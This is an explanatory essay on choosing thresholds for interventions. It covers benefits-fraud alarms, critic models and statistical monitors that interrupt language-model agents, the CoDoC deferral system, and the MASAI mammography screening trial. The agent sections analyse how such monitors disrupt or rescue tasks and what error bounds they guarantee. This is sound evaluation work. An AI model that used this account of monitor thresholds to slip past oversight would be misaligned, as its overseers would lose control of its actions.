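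Effectiveness is the share of the overpayment that the agency has not yet paid when it intervenes. In a hypothetical case, a claimant would receive 1,000 euros a month for five months without being entitled to it, and an investigation costs 300 euros.

| Months of overpayment so far | Effectiveness | Money still to save | Investigate if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5,000 euros | 6% |
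| 1 | 80% | 4,000 euros | 7.5% |
| 2 | 60% | 3,000 euros | 10% |
| 3 | 40% | 2,000 euros | 15% |
| 4 | 20% | 1,000 euros | 30% |

This calculation still assumes that every investigation finds the problem and stops all later payments. If investigators succeed only half the time, every threshold in the table doubles.

The records cover 34,627 cases, about 20% of which ended in an overpayment. Teinemaa and colleagues replaced the agency's actual costs with a range of ratios, setting the cost of an intervention at 1 and the cost of a bad outcome between 1 and 20. In the main tests, an intervention's effectiveness fell linearly from the first event of a case to the last.

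They tuned the threshold by replaying finished cases that the prediction model had not trained on. For each candidate threshold, they found the first event at which the predicted probability reached it and calculated what the case would have cost. Suppose an intervention costs 1, a bad outcome costs 10, and the alarm comes after the fifth of 20 events in a case that ended badly. The intervention is then 75% effective, and the case costs 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.5 instead of 10. An alarm in a case that ended well adds 1. They added up the costs of all the cases and kept the threshold with the lowest total. The probabilities don't have to be calibrated, as long as they rank the cases reasonably well.

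The cheapest policy was never to intervene when a bad outcome cost no more than an intervention, and to intervene in every case from the start when it cost far more. This is because, with 20% bad outcomes, intervening everywhere lowers the total cost only if 0.2 · eff · c_out exceeds c_in, so a bad outcome must cost more than five times as much as an intervention even at full effectiveness. Between these extremes, an alarm has to pick out higher-risk cases. The tuned threshold did at least as well as never intervening, always intervening or using a threshold of 0.5, with one small exception in a dataset of traffic fines.

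Replaying old cases shows when an alarm would have sounded and whether it would have been right, but not whether the intervention would have worked. Teinemaa and colleagues supplied the intervention's effectiveness themselves, so the reported savings depend on that figure. They acknowledge that a full evaluation would compare an organisation's costs before and after it adopts the system. They also assume that every alarm leads to an intervention, however busy the staff are.

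### Waiting for more evidence

The table shows the cost of delay, but waiting can also bring better evidence. Suppose the claimant is suspected of having been overpaid for two months, and next month's income form will show whether the suspicion is right. At a probability of 12%, investigating now saves 0.12 × 3,000 − 300 = 60 euros on average. Waiting saves 0.12 × (2,000 − 300) = 204 euros, because the agency then pays for an investigation only if the suspicion is right. Investigating now is better only above a probability of 23%, compared with the table's threshold of 10%.

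Evidence is seldom that conclusive, so Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues use a simpler rule. The system raises an alarm only when the predicted probability has stayed above the threshold for a set number of consecutive events, so that a single odd event doesn't trigger an investigation. They tune the delay together with the threshold and report that delays lowered net costs.

They also report lower costs when the threshold changes as a case progresses. Teinemaa and colleagues had found that using a separate threshold for each number of events did worse than using a single one. The later system divides a case into a few longer stages, which probably helps because each threshold is then based on more past cases.

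Staff may also have a choice of interventions. Suppose a suspected card fraud would cost a bank 1,000 euros, and either blocking the card or phoning the customer would prevent it. Blocking costs 5 euros, plus 60 if the customer is honest, while a call costs 15, plus 5 if the customer is honest. By the formula above, a call is worthwhile once the probability of fraud exceeds 2%, and blocking is better above 82%. The bank therefore needs one threshold for intervening at all and another for blocking the card instead of calling.

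### When a warning makes an agent fail

In the process model, a needless intervention adds a cost but leaves the good outcome intact. In other settings, it can turn a success into a failure. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues measured this in *The Intervention Paradox* (2026) using software agents, in which a language model works through a task step by step. At each step, a second model, the critic, estimated how likely the task was to fail. When the estimate exceeded a threshold, usually 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a message telling it to reconsider. The system could intervene up to three times per task.

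They ran the same tasks with and without the critic. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without it. The recovery rate r is the share of those failures that become successes, and the disruption rate d is the share of successes that become failures. The success rate therefore changes by

p · r − (1 − p) · d,

which is positive when

p > d / (r + d).

In one run, an agent using the small model Qwen-3-8B answered 100 questions from HotPotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents. Without the critic, it got 58 right and 42 wrong. With the critic, it recovered 7 of the failures but lost 11 of the successes, a recovery rate of 7/42 = 16.7% and a disruption rate of 11/58 = 19.0%. At these rates, intervention helps only if more than 53% of the answers would be wrong without it. Here 42% were, so the critic reduced the number of correct answers from 58 to 54.

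This condition is the process-alarm threshold in another form. If the intervention itself costs nothing and a failure costs 1, then eff equals r, c_com equals d, and the earlier formula becomes d/(r + d).

Changing the threshold did not solve the problem. Vasudev and colleagues tried six thresholds between 0.4 and 0.9, and none matched the 57% that the agent averaged over three runs without intervention. The highest result was 54%, at a threshold of 0.7. These figures are too noisy to identify the best threshold, and the three-point loss at 0.7 could be due to chance. At 0.6, for example, this test gave 51%, while the average over three runs was 54.7%.

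The critic had seemed very accurate on stored runs, with an AUC of 0.98 for this agent. But in the run with 58 successes, it stepped in three times on 78 of the 100 questions. Only 42 answers would have been wrong, so it interrupted at least 36 that would have been right, and these false alarms were part of the problem.

To test the intervention separately, Vasudev and colleagues estimated that success would rise from 57% to 64.7% if the critic flagged only the tasks that would fail. Better alerts could therefore turn the loss into a gain, but the intervention would still fix only about 18% of the failures. A better critic would also change the balance of disruption and recovery by leaving alone the tasks that were going well, which qualifies their claim that moving the threshold leaves that balance unchanged.

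All the disruptions analysed came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. In one case, the question was which actor from *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent had the answer, but after three interventions it kept searching until it ran out of steps without answering. Interventions did far more harm to another agent, based on MiniMax-M2.1. Its success rate fell from 64% to between 35% and 38%, and the share of questions it left unanswered rose from 3% to 46%.

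The 53% figure for Qwen-3-8B does not carry over to other tasks. On GAIA, a set of harder tasks involving web searches and other tools, the same agent failed 81% of the time without intervention. If the 53% limit applied there, intervening should have raised the success rate, but it fell from 19% to between 9% and 15%. The recovery and disruption rates must have differed there, so a team has to measure them on its own tasks.

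In all these experiments, the intervention was automatic and no person judged whether an alert was right, so the results apply to human review only by analogy. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong can leave an answer alone, but the agent had to continue after its last action was undone or it was shown a warning. The closest equivalent in human review is a reviewer who overturns a correct decision because the alert made them doubt it.

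### A small trial before setting the threshold

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running 50 to 100 tasks with and without intervention before deploying it. They tried this on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores in which Qwen-3-8B nearly always failed. In a trial of 50 tasks, the recovery rate was 12% and the disruption rate 56%, so intervention should help if more than 82% of tasks fail. In the trial, 89% failed. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best variant raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

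The trial was weaker evidence than this success suggests. Its percentages are consistent with 16 recoveries and 9 disruptions across three runs of the 50 tasks. If intervention made no difference, chance would produce a split at least that favourable about 11% of the time. The formula adds no evidence when all three rates come from the same trial, because it then only shows whether more tasks succeeded with intervention.

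Small trials are best at detecting severe harm. If 18 of every 100 tasks change outcome, as in the HotPotQA run, a 50-task trial measures the change in success rate with a standard error of 6 percentage points. Such a trial can detect a collapse like MiniMax's, but not a loss of three points. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 1,800 tasks.

Some tasks also change outcome without any intervention, because an agent doesn't behave identically each time. Vasudev and colleagues calculate that picking the better of two complete runs would raise Qwen-3-8B's success on HotPotQA from 57% to 68%. If both runs were without the critic, about 11 of every 100 tasks failed on the first run and succeeded on the second. A trial should therefore include a second set of runs without intervention, to measure how many apparent recoveries and disruptions are due to chance.

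A benefits agency can't process the same claim twice, but it can choose at random which suspicious claims to investigate, since a limited budget leaves some unexamined anyway. The hypothetical trial below has three risk bands of 200 cases each, and staff intervene in a random half of each band. Each intervention costs 100 euros and each bad outcome costs 1,000 euros. Needless interventions have no extra cost.

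| Risk band | Bad outcomes in 100 cases without intervention | Bad outcomes in 100 cases with intervention | Net saving from 100 interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 65 | −5,000 euros |
| Middle | 40 | 22 | +8,000 euros |
| Low | 10 | 7 | −7,000 euros |

The risk score ranks the cases correctly, but most of the highest-risk cases cannot be helped. With 100 cases in each band, flagging only the high band loses 5,000 euros, flagging the top two bands gains 3,000, and flagging all three loses 4,000. The best policy is to intervene only in the middle band, which gains 8,000. If intervening lost money in every band, no threshold on this score would be worth using.

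Interventions in the high band prevented an estimated 5 bad outcomes per 100 cases in the trial, below the 10 needed to break even. But with 100 cases in each group, the standard error is about 6.6 per 100, so the agency can't yet rule out that intervening in these cases is worthwhile. Reducing the standard error to 2 per 100 would take about 1,100 cases in each group.

Shoush and Dumas (2022), in *When to intervene?*, use past records to estimate the effect of intervening in individual cases. Their example is a bank that makes a second offer to loan applicants who seem likely to decline the first. One model predicts how likely a case is to end badly, and another estimates how much the intervention would change that probability. The method selects cases using both estimates and the uncertainty of the prediction. It also compares acting now with waiting for the next event, since staff may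 not be free to handle every case. Shoush and Dumas report a higher total gain than earlier methods on a real event log.

Past records can bias such a model's estimates. Bank staff may have made second offers mainly to applicants who sounded interested on the phone and were more likely to accept anyway. The model can correct for this only if the bank recorded their interest. Assigning second offers at random avoids the problem, so even a small trial is a useful check on estimates from old records.

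### What a limit on false interventions guarantees

*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) limits how often a monitor interrupts an agent that would have succeeded. The monitor learns simple rules from finished runs, such as whether the agent has repeated a failed action. At each step, it checks which rules fire and updates a running total of evidence that starts at 1. It intervenes when the total reaches 1/α, where α is a small number set by the operator.

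In the experiment, α was 0.01, so the evidence had to reach 100 before the monitor intervened. With the settings used, each step at which the rules fired multiplied the evidence by about 1.07, and each silent step multiplied it by about 0.77. If the rules fired at every step, the monitor would intervene after 73 steps. One silent step cancels about four steps at which the rules fired, so a brief run of errors isn't enough to stop an agent.

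Chen and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probability of intervening in a run that would have succeeded. The bound holds with a chosen level of confidence and has two parts, one for errors in learning the rules and one for the betting procedure that accumulates the evidence. In their illustration, the first part is 2%, and the total is at most 3% with α at 0.01 and 7% with α at 0.05. They also prove a similar bound on missed failures, but this bound becomes weaker as α falls.

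Both bounds depend on two assumptions. The first is that future successes resemble past successes, and future failures resemble past failures, closely enough that shuffling the order within each group would not change the statistics. A new version of the agent could break this assumption. The second is that the monitor behaves nearly the same when some of its training runs are replaced with other runs from the same population.

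The test used a small coding agent on software repair tasks. Of the 120 tasks held back for evaluation, the agent would have solved 22. The monitor stopped 29 of the 98 failing runs and 3 of the 22 successful ones, a false-intervention rate of 13.6%. With so few successes, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 35%. The monitor had also learned from only 34 successful runs. For a sample of that size, the paper's simplified formula gives a limit of at least 36% at 95% confidence, even if the monitor is perfectly stable. The exact calculation can give a tighter limit.

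Chen and colleagues report that the share of completed runs with a correct result rose from 18.3% to 21.6%. The number of correct results, however, fell from 22 to 19. Stopping a run can't rescue it, so the recovery rate is zero and the only possible gain is saved computation. The monitor saved 34% of the tokens (the units of text that the model reads and writes), which cut the tokens used per solved task by about 24%. This saving is worthwhile for a team with more tasks than it has computing time for, but not for one that needs to solve as many of these 120 tasks as possible.

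The guarantee covers the decision to intervene but not what the intervention achieves. Chen and colleagues note that the effect of the chosen action depends on the application. They suggest stopping the run, requiring a new plan or handing the task to a more capable model, among other options. A limit on false interventions caps the harm, because an intervention can disrupt only the successful runs in which it occurs. In their test, at most three successes were at risk. If a stronger model had taken over the 32 interrupted runs and lost all three successes, rescuing at least four of the 29 failures would still have raised the number of solved tasks. A team would have to test the handover to find out whether the stronger model could do that.

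## Breast cancer screening: a threshold tested in practice

The most direct way to test a threshold is to apply it to half of the cases, chosen at random, and handle the rest as usual. Radiologists in southwest Sweden did this with 105,934 women who came for breast screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read a woman's mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The budget here is radiologists' reading time, and the threshold rations only the second readings.

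### One reader or two

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram. At the Malmö unit that read the trial's scans, the second reader can see the first reader's assessment. Either can refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one extra cancer for about every 2,300 second readings.

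In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10, on a scale meant to place about a tenth of scans at each level. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, so the planned budget was a second reading for about 10% of women. Only 7.2% of the 53,000 women had a score of 10, a shortfall far too large to be chance. The women in Malmö evidently had a different mix of scores from the scans used to calibrate the scale. The researchers also set a cut-off of 9.8, based on scores in the screening population itself, to pick out the riskiest 1%, and it flagged 1.2%.

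Radiologists could see the risk score in their worklist and next to the image. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots. Lång and colleagues limited the marks to these scans because too many might distract radiologists or cause false positives. Radiologists had to examine each scan without the marks before switching them on. For the riskiest 1%, they were instructed to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

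The table shows the AI group among the first 80,000 women, leaving out 306 whose scans the program could not score.

| Risk score | Women | Radiologists per scan | Marks | Cancers found at screening | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | one | no | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | one | yes | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | two | yes | 208 | 72.3 |

The value of a second reading depends on how many cancers the first reader misses. If a second reader added 10% to the cancers found in each row, second readings would find one extra cancer per 140 scans with a score of 10, one per 2,100 with a score of 8 or 9, and one per 50,000 with a lower score. On that assumption, the second readings added by lowering the cut-off to 8 would find extra cancers at about the same rate as those in an ordinary programme, but lowering it further would find almost no more.

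The trial can't be used to check the 10% figure for scores below 10, because those scans normally had no second reader. Earlier studies with the same version of Transpara offer some support for the cut-off. Lång and colleagues reported that 45% of the cancers found between screening rounds had a score of 10 on the previous scan.

### Readings saved and cancers found

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results for all participants. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the cancers diagnosed after a normal result. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and the last column is calculated from the counts.

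| | AI-supported (53,043 women) | Standard double reading (52,872 women) | Ratio | Difference per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 | 0.56 | 920 fewer |
| Cancers found at screening | 338, or 6.4 per 1,000 (5.7–7.1) | 262, or 5.0 per 1,000 (4.4–5.6) | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) | 1.4 more |
| Recalls | 1,110, or 2.1% (2.0–2.2) | 1,027, or 1.9% (1.8–2.1) | 1.08 (0.99–1.17) | 1.5 more |
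| False positives | 772, or 1.5% (1.4–1.6) | 765, or 1.4% (1.3–1.6) | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) | 0.1 more |
| Interval cancers | 82, or 1.55 per 1,000 (1.23–1.92) | 93, or 1.76 per 1,000 (1.42–2.15) | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) | 0.2 fewer |

Standard screening took 2,075 readings per 1,000 women and AI-supported screening took 1,155, including readings at consensus meetings in both cases. The 1,155 consist of 1,000 first readings, 72 second readings of scans that scored 10, about 7 second readings of scans without a score, and 76 readings at consensus meetings.

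Nobody measured how long the readings took. At 50 readings an hour, the rate Lång and colleagues assume, the saving is about 18 hours per 1,000 women. The true saving may be lower because most of the second readings avoided were of low-risk scans, which are probably quick to read, and because checking the marks takes time.

The extra cancers amount to 1.4 per 1,000 women (95% confidence interval roughly 0.5 to 2.3). They account for nearly all of the AI group's 83 extra recalls, of which 76 led to a cancer diagnosis and 7 were false positives.

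### Interval cancers as a measure of missed cases

A woman with a normal result has no biopsy, so screening alone can't show how many cancers it misses. MASAI's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which Gommers and colleagues define as breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last scheduled one. Counting these cancers partly addresses the problem of selective feedback, because it reveals some of the errors among women who were not recalled.

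The trial aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. It succeeded, because the upper end of the confidence interval is an increase of 18%. It did not show a decrease. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the result as 12% fewer interval cancers, but the difference between 82 and 93 cancers could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Gommers and colleagues wrote that the study "was not powered to show superiority" (quoted in Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

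The upper limit, an 18% increase, is a pessimistic estimate and would mean about 0.3 additional interval cancers per 1,000 women, or one for every 2,900 readings saved. The best estimate is that the saving came with slightly fewer interval cancers.

Many interval cancers come from tumours that were invisible on the earlier scan or grew after it, rather than from reading errors. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists found visible signs of cancer in 31% of the women. If the same share applied to the 93 interval cancers under standard screening, better reading could have caught about 29. Even a large improvement in reading would therefore reduce the total only modestly. The count of interval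 cancers also leaves out slow-growing tumours that radiologists miss in one screening round and find in the next.

Gommers and colleagues report a clearer difference in sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found. It was 80.5% with AI (95% confidence interval 76.4–84.2) and 73.8% without it (68.9–78.3). Most of this increase comes from the extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the group without AI did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4% (338/431). So finding more cancers at screening can raise sensitivity without reducing interval cancers, even if the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

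### Separating the cut-off from the marks

The trial compares standard screening with several changes made together. In the AI group, most scans had one reader, and radiologists saw risk scores and marks and had special instructions for the riskiest 1% of scans. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

The saving in readings came from the cut-off, which removed about 921 second readings per 1,000 women, while hardly anything else in the count changed. The trial can't isolate the cut-off's effect on cancer detection. Dropping most second readings should by itself have lost some cancers, perhaps up to the 0.44 per 1,000 in the meta-analysis. But detection rose, so the scores, marks and instructions probably more than made up for the loss, though the trial doesn't show how much each contributed.

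The cut-off may also have changed how radiologists read. It sorted the scans into one worklist with about 1 cancer per 1,000 women and another with 72. Lång and colleagues deliberately showed readers the scores, expecting the difference in cancer frequency to make them recall fewer healthy women from the low-risk list and miss fewer cancers on the high-risk one. This hypothesis is plausible, so a hospital that copied the cut-off but hid the scores might get different results.

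In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, radiologists read scans without seeing the AI's results. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a scan above a preset score went to the consensus meeting even if no radiologist had selected it. Hernström and colleagues put the increase in detection at 4% to 5% in two studies that added AI to a single reader. One of these studies was Swedish and used a threshold in this way. The increase in MASAI was much larger, which would make sense if seeing the scores and marks helps radiologists. However, the studies used different software, and MASAI's confidence interval extends down to 9%.

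A four-group trial could separate the effects of the cut-off and the marks by testing the cut-off and double reading, each with and without marks. With MASAI's 106,000 women, it could measure the average effect of each about as precisely as MASAI measured the effect of the whole arrangement. But testing whether marks help more when there is only one reader would require about four times as many women, for an effect of the same size.

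Scoring the control group's mammograms after the fact would be cheaper. Lång told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that her team plans to do this to study how AI influences radiologists. The same data could show how many cancers with scores below 10 only the second reader noticed. That number would directly estimate how many cancers would be missed if mammograms below the cut-off had only one reader, working without AI.

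### CoDoC: learning when to defer from past data

MASAI's researchers chose a cut-off and then tested it. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023) instead describes CoDoC, a system that learns from old records when to trust a diagnostic model. CoDoC, which came mainly from Google and DeepMind, either accepts the model's decision, in which case no clinician reads the scan, or sends the scan to clinicians, who read it without AI.

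The method needs three facts about each past case: the model's confidence score, the clinicians' decision and whether the woman had cancer. It leaves the diagnostic model unchanged, so a hospital can use it with a commercial product that it can't retrain. The procedure has three steps:

1. CoDoC divides past cases into four groups, according to whether the woman had cancer and whether the clinicians thought she did. It estimates how the model's scores are distributed in each group.
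2. At every possible score, it compares the expected results of relying on the model and of deferring. The user sets the relative weight of sensitivity and specificity, which is the share of healthy women correctly cleared.
3. It defers at those scores where clinicians have the advantage.

Suppose the model would clear a woman with score z. Deferring helps if she has cancer and the clinicians recall her, and does harm if she is healthy and they recall her. With a weight of w on sensitivity and 1 − w on specificity, CoDoC should defer when

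w · a(z) > (1 − w) · b(z),

where a(z) is how common it is among women with cancer to have score z and be recalled by clinicians, and b(z) is the same for healthy women. If the model would recall the woman, the comparison uses the cases that clinicians would clear. Unlike the two-threshold policy for a perfect reviewer, this takes account of clinicians' mistakes at each score.

The distributions must be smoothed because there are few cancers to learn from. The UK training set had 12,169 cases but only 243 cancers. With so few cancers, many different pairs of cut-offs give the same result on past cases, and some of those pairs work badly on new cases. Smoothing spreads the evidence from each case over nearby scores, and a separate set of cases determines how much smoothing to use.

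The objective does not penalize reading time, so the number of scans sent to clinicians depends on where they do better than the AI. A hospital with a fixed budget would have to add a penalty for each reading.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 women screened in England between 2012 and 2015, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
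|---|---|---|
| First reader | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Two readers, with a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The CoDoC paper reports that the system cut false positives by 25% and clinical workload by 66% compared with double reading, while finding as many cancers. The specificities in the table imply a smaller reduction in false positives, of about a fifth. When set to favour sensitivity, CoDoC found about 0.5 more cancers per 1,000 women but caused about 10 more false positives. The paper classes this specificity as non-inferior because it used a non-inferiority margin of five percentage points, which is very wide for a programme that recalls only a few per cent of women.

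Results from the United States were also favourable, but one of the two test sets had only about 30 cancers. In tuberculosis screening with chest X-rays, with three of five commercial products, CoDoC did better than both the clinicians and the model. Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no rule based on the confidence score could have significantly improved the results with the other two.

All these tests reused decisions that clinicians had made in ordinary work. As with the Serengeti photographs, such records can't show how well people do once a system passes them its hard cases. MASAI's radiologists, by contrast, worked under the new arrangement. The records also can't show what would have happened if a woman whom only the model flagged for recall had gone for tests straight away.

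No prospective trial of CoDoC seems to have followed the original work, which Google DeepMind (2023) described as set in a "hypothetical medical setting". Google's later studies with the UK's National Health Service tested AI in other roles. The abstract reproduced by France's Institut national du cancer describes a retrospective study of 115,973 mammograms and a trial run with 9,266 cases at 12 sites, in which the AI did not affect patients' care. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes a companion study in which AI replaced the second reader. These studies provide little evidence about whether CoDoC's rule for deferring would work in a clinic.

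### Objections to the MASAI result

The most serious objection is overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused illness. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Hernström and colleagues point out that low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, a common source of overdiagnosis, did not increase; each group had three cases. They also found more small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, which is what earlier detection should produce.

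The evidence on invasive cancers is less reassuring. The number of lowest-grade cancers rose from 67 to 100, accounting for 33 of the 53 extra cases. Low-grade tumours tend to grow slowly, so some of these may have posed little danger. The number of triple-negative cancers, which are more aggressive, rose from 6 to 16, but the confidence interval for the ratio is wide, from 1.04 to 6.79.

By the end of follow-up, 420 women in the AI group had a known cancer, compared with 355 in the control group. A gap this large would arise by chance in only about 2 of 100 such trials. Many of the extra cancers would probably have appeared at a later screening, but others might never have appeared. Lång's team plans to study the next round, when the AI group should have fewer cancers if AI found them early. That comparison will be hard to interpret if radiologists use AI for both groups by then, because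 they could start to find harmless tumours in the control group too. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce the method.

Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) quotes Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, on the limits of a trial in one country. Sweden recalls few women, and the trial did not record ethnicity. Studies elsewhere suggest that AI can raise detection in other programmes too. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites two non-randomised studies with increases of 17% and 18%, and *AI breast cancer screening detects 10% more cases* (Pickover, 2026) reports a 10.4% increase in a British trial of another product. These studies did not all use MASAI's arrangement, so they are stronger evidence for using AI in screening than for this cut-off.

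The saving also depends on how many radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the United States, usually only one does, so a rule that gave 7% of women a second reading would add work. AI might still improve detection there, and *A Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance* (Elmore and Miglioretti, 2025) sets out a protocol to test this.

There is less evidence to answer the objection about experienced readers. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years' experience of reading screening mammograms. The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the riskiest 1%, despite the instruction to recall all but obvious false positives. Recalling all of these women would have added about 400 recalls, or 7.5 per 1,000 women. A less experienced team might defer to the score more often, and we can't tell from the trial how many false positives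 that would cause. Lång and colleagues expect other programmes to have to reconsider who is qualified to read alone.

Experience with the system may also matter. The increase in detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the full trial, which implies an increase of almost 60% among the last 26,000. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to use the AI and came to trust it more. Chance could also explain this, since a difference this large between the earlier and later women would occur about one time in six even if nothing had changed. Growing trust is also a risk, because radiologists who rely too much on a low score may overlook a cancer in a scan that nobody else will read.

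The last objection is that the cut-off applies only to one version of one company's score. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of Transpara on Norwegian mammograms. The version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. The share of interval cancers with a score of 10 hardly changed, at 45.0% and 44.5%. The newer version therefore ranks detected cancers higher, but it may do no better at directing second readers to the cancers that screening misses. Lång and colleagues plan to store the MASAI mammograms so that researchers can run updated programs on them. This would show how many second readings a new version requires at a given cut-off and which known cancers it leaves to a single reader, but not how radiologists would respond to the new scores.
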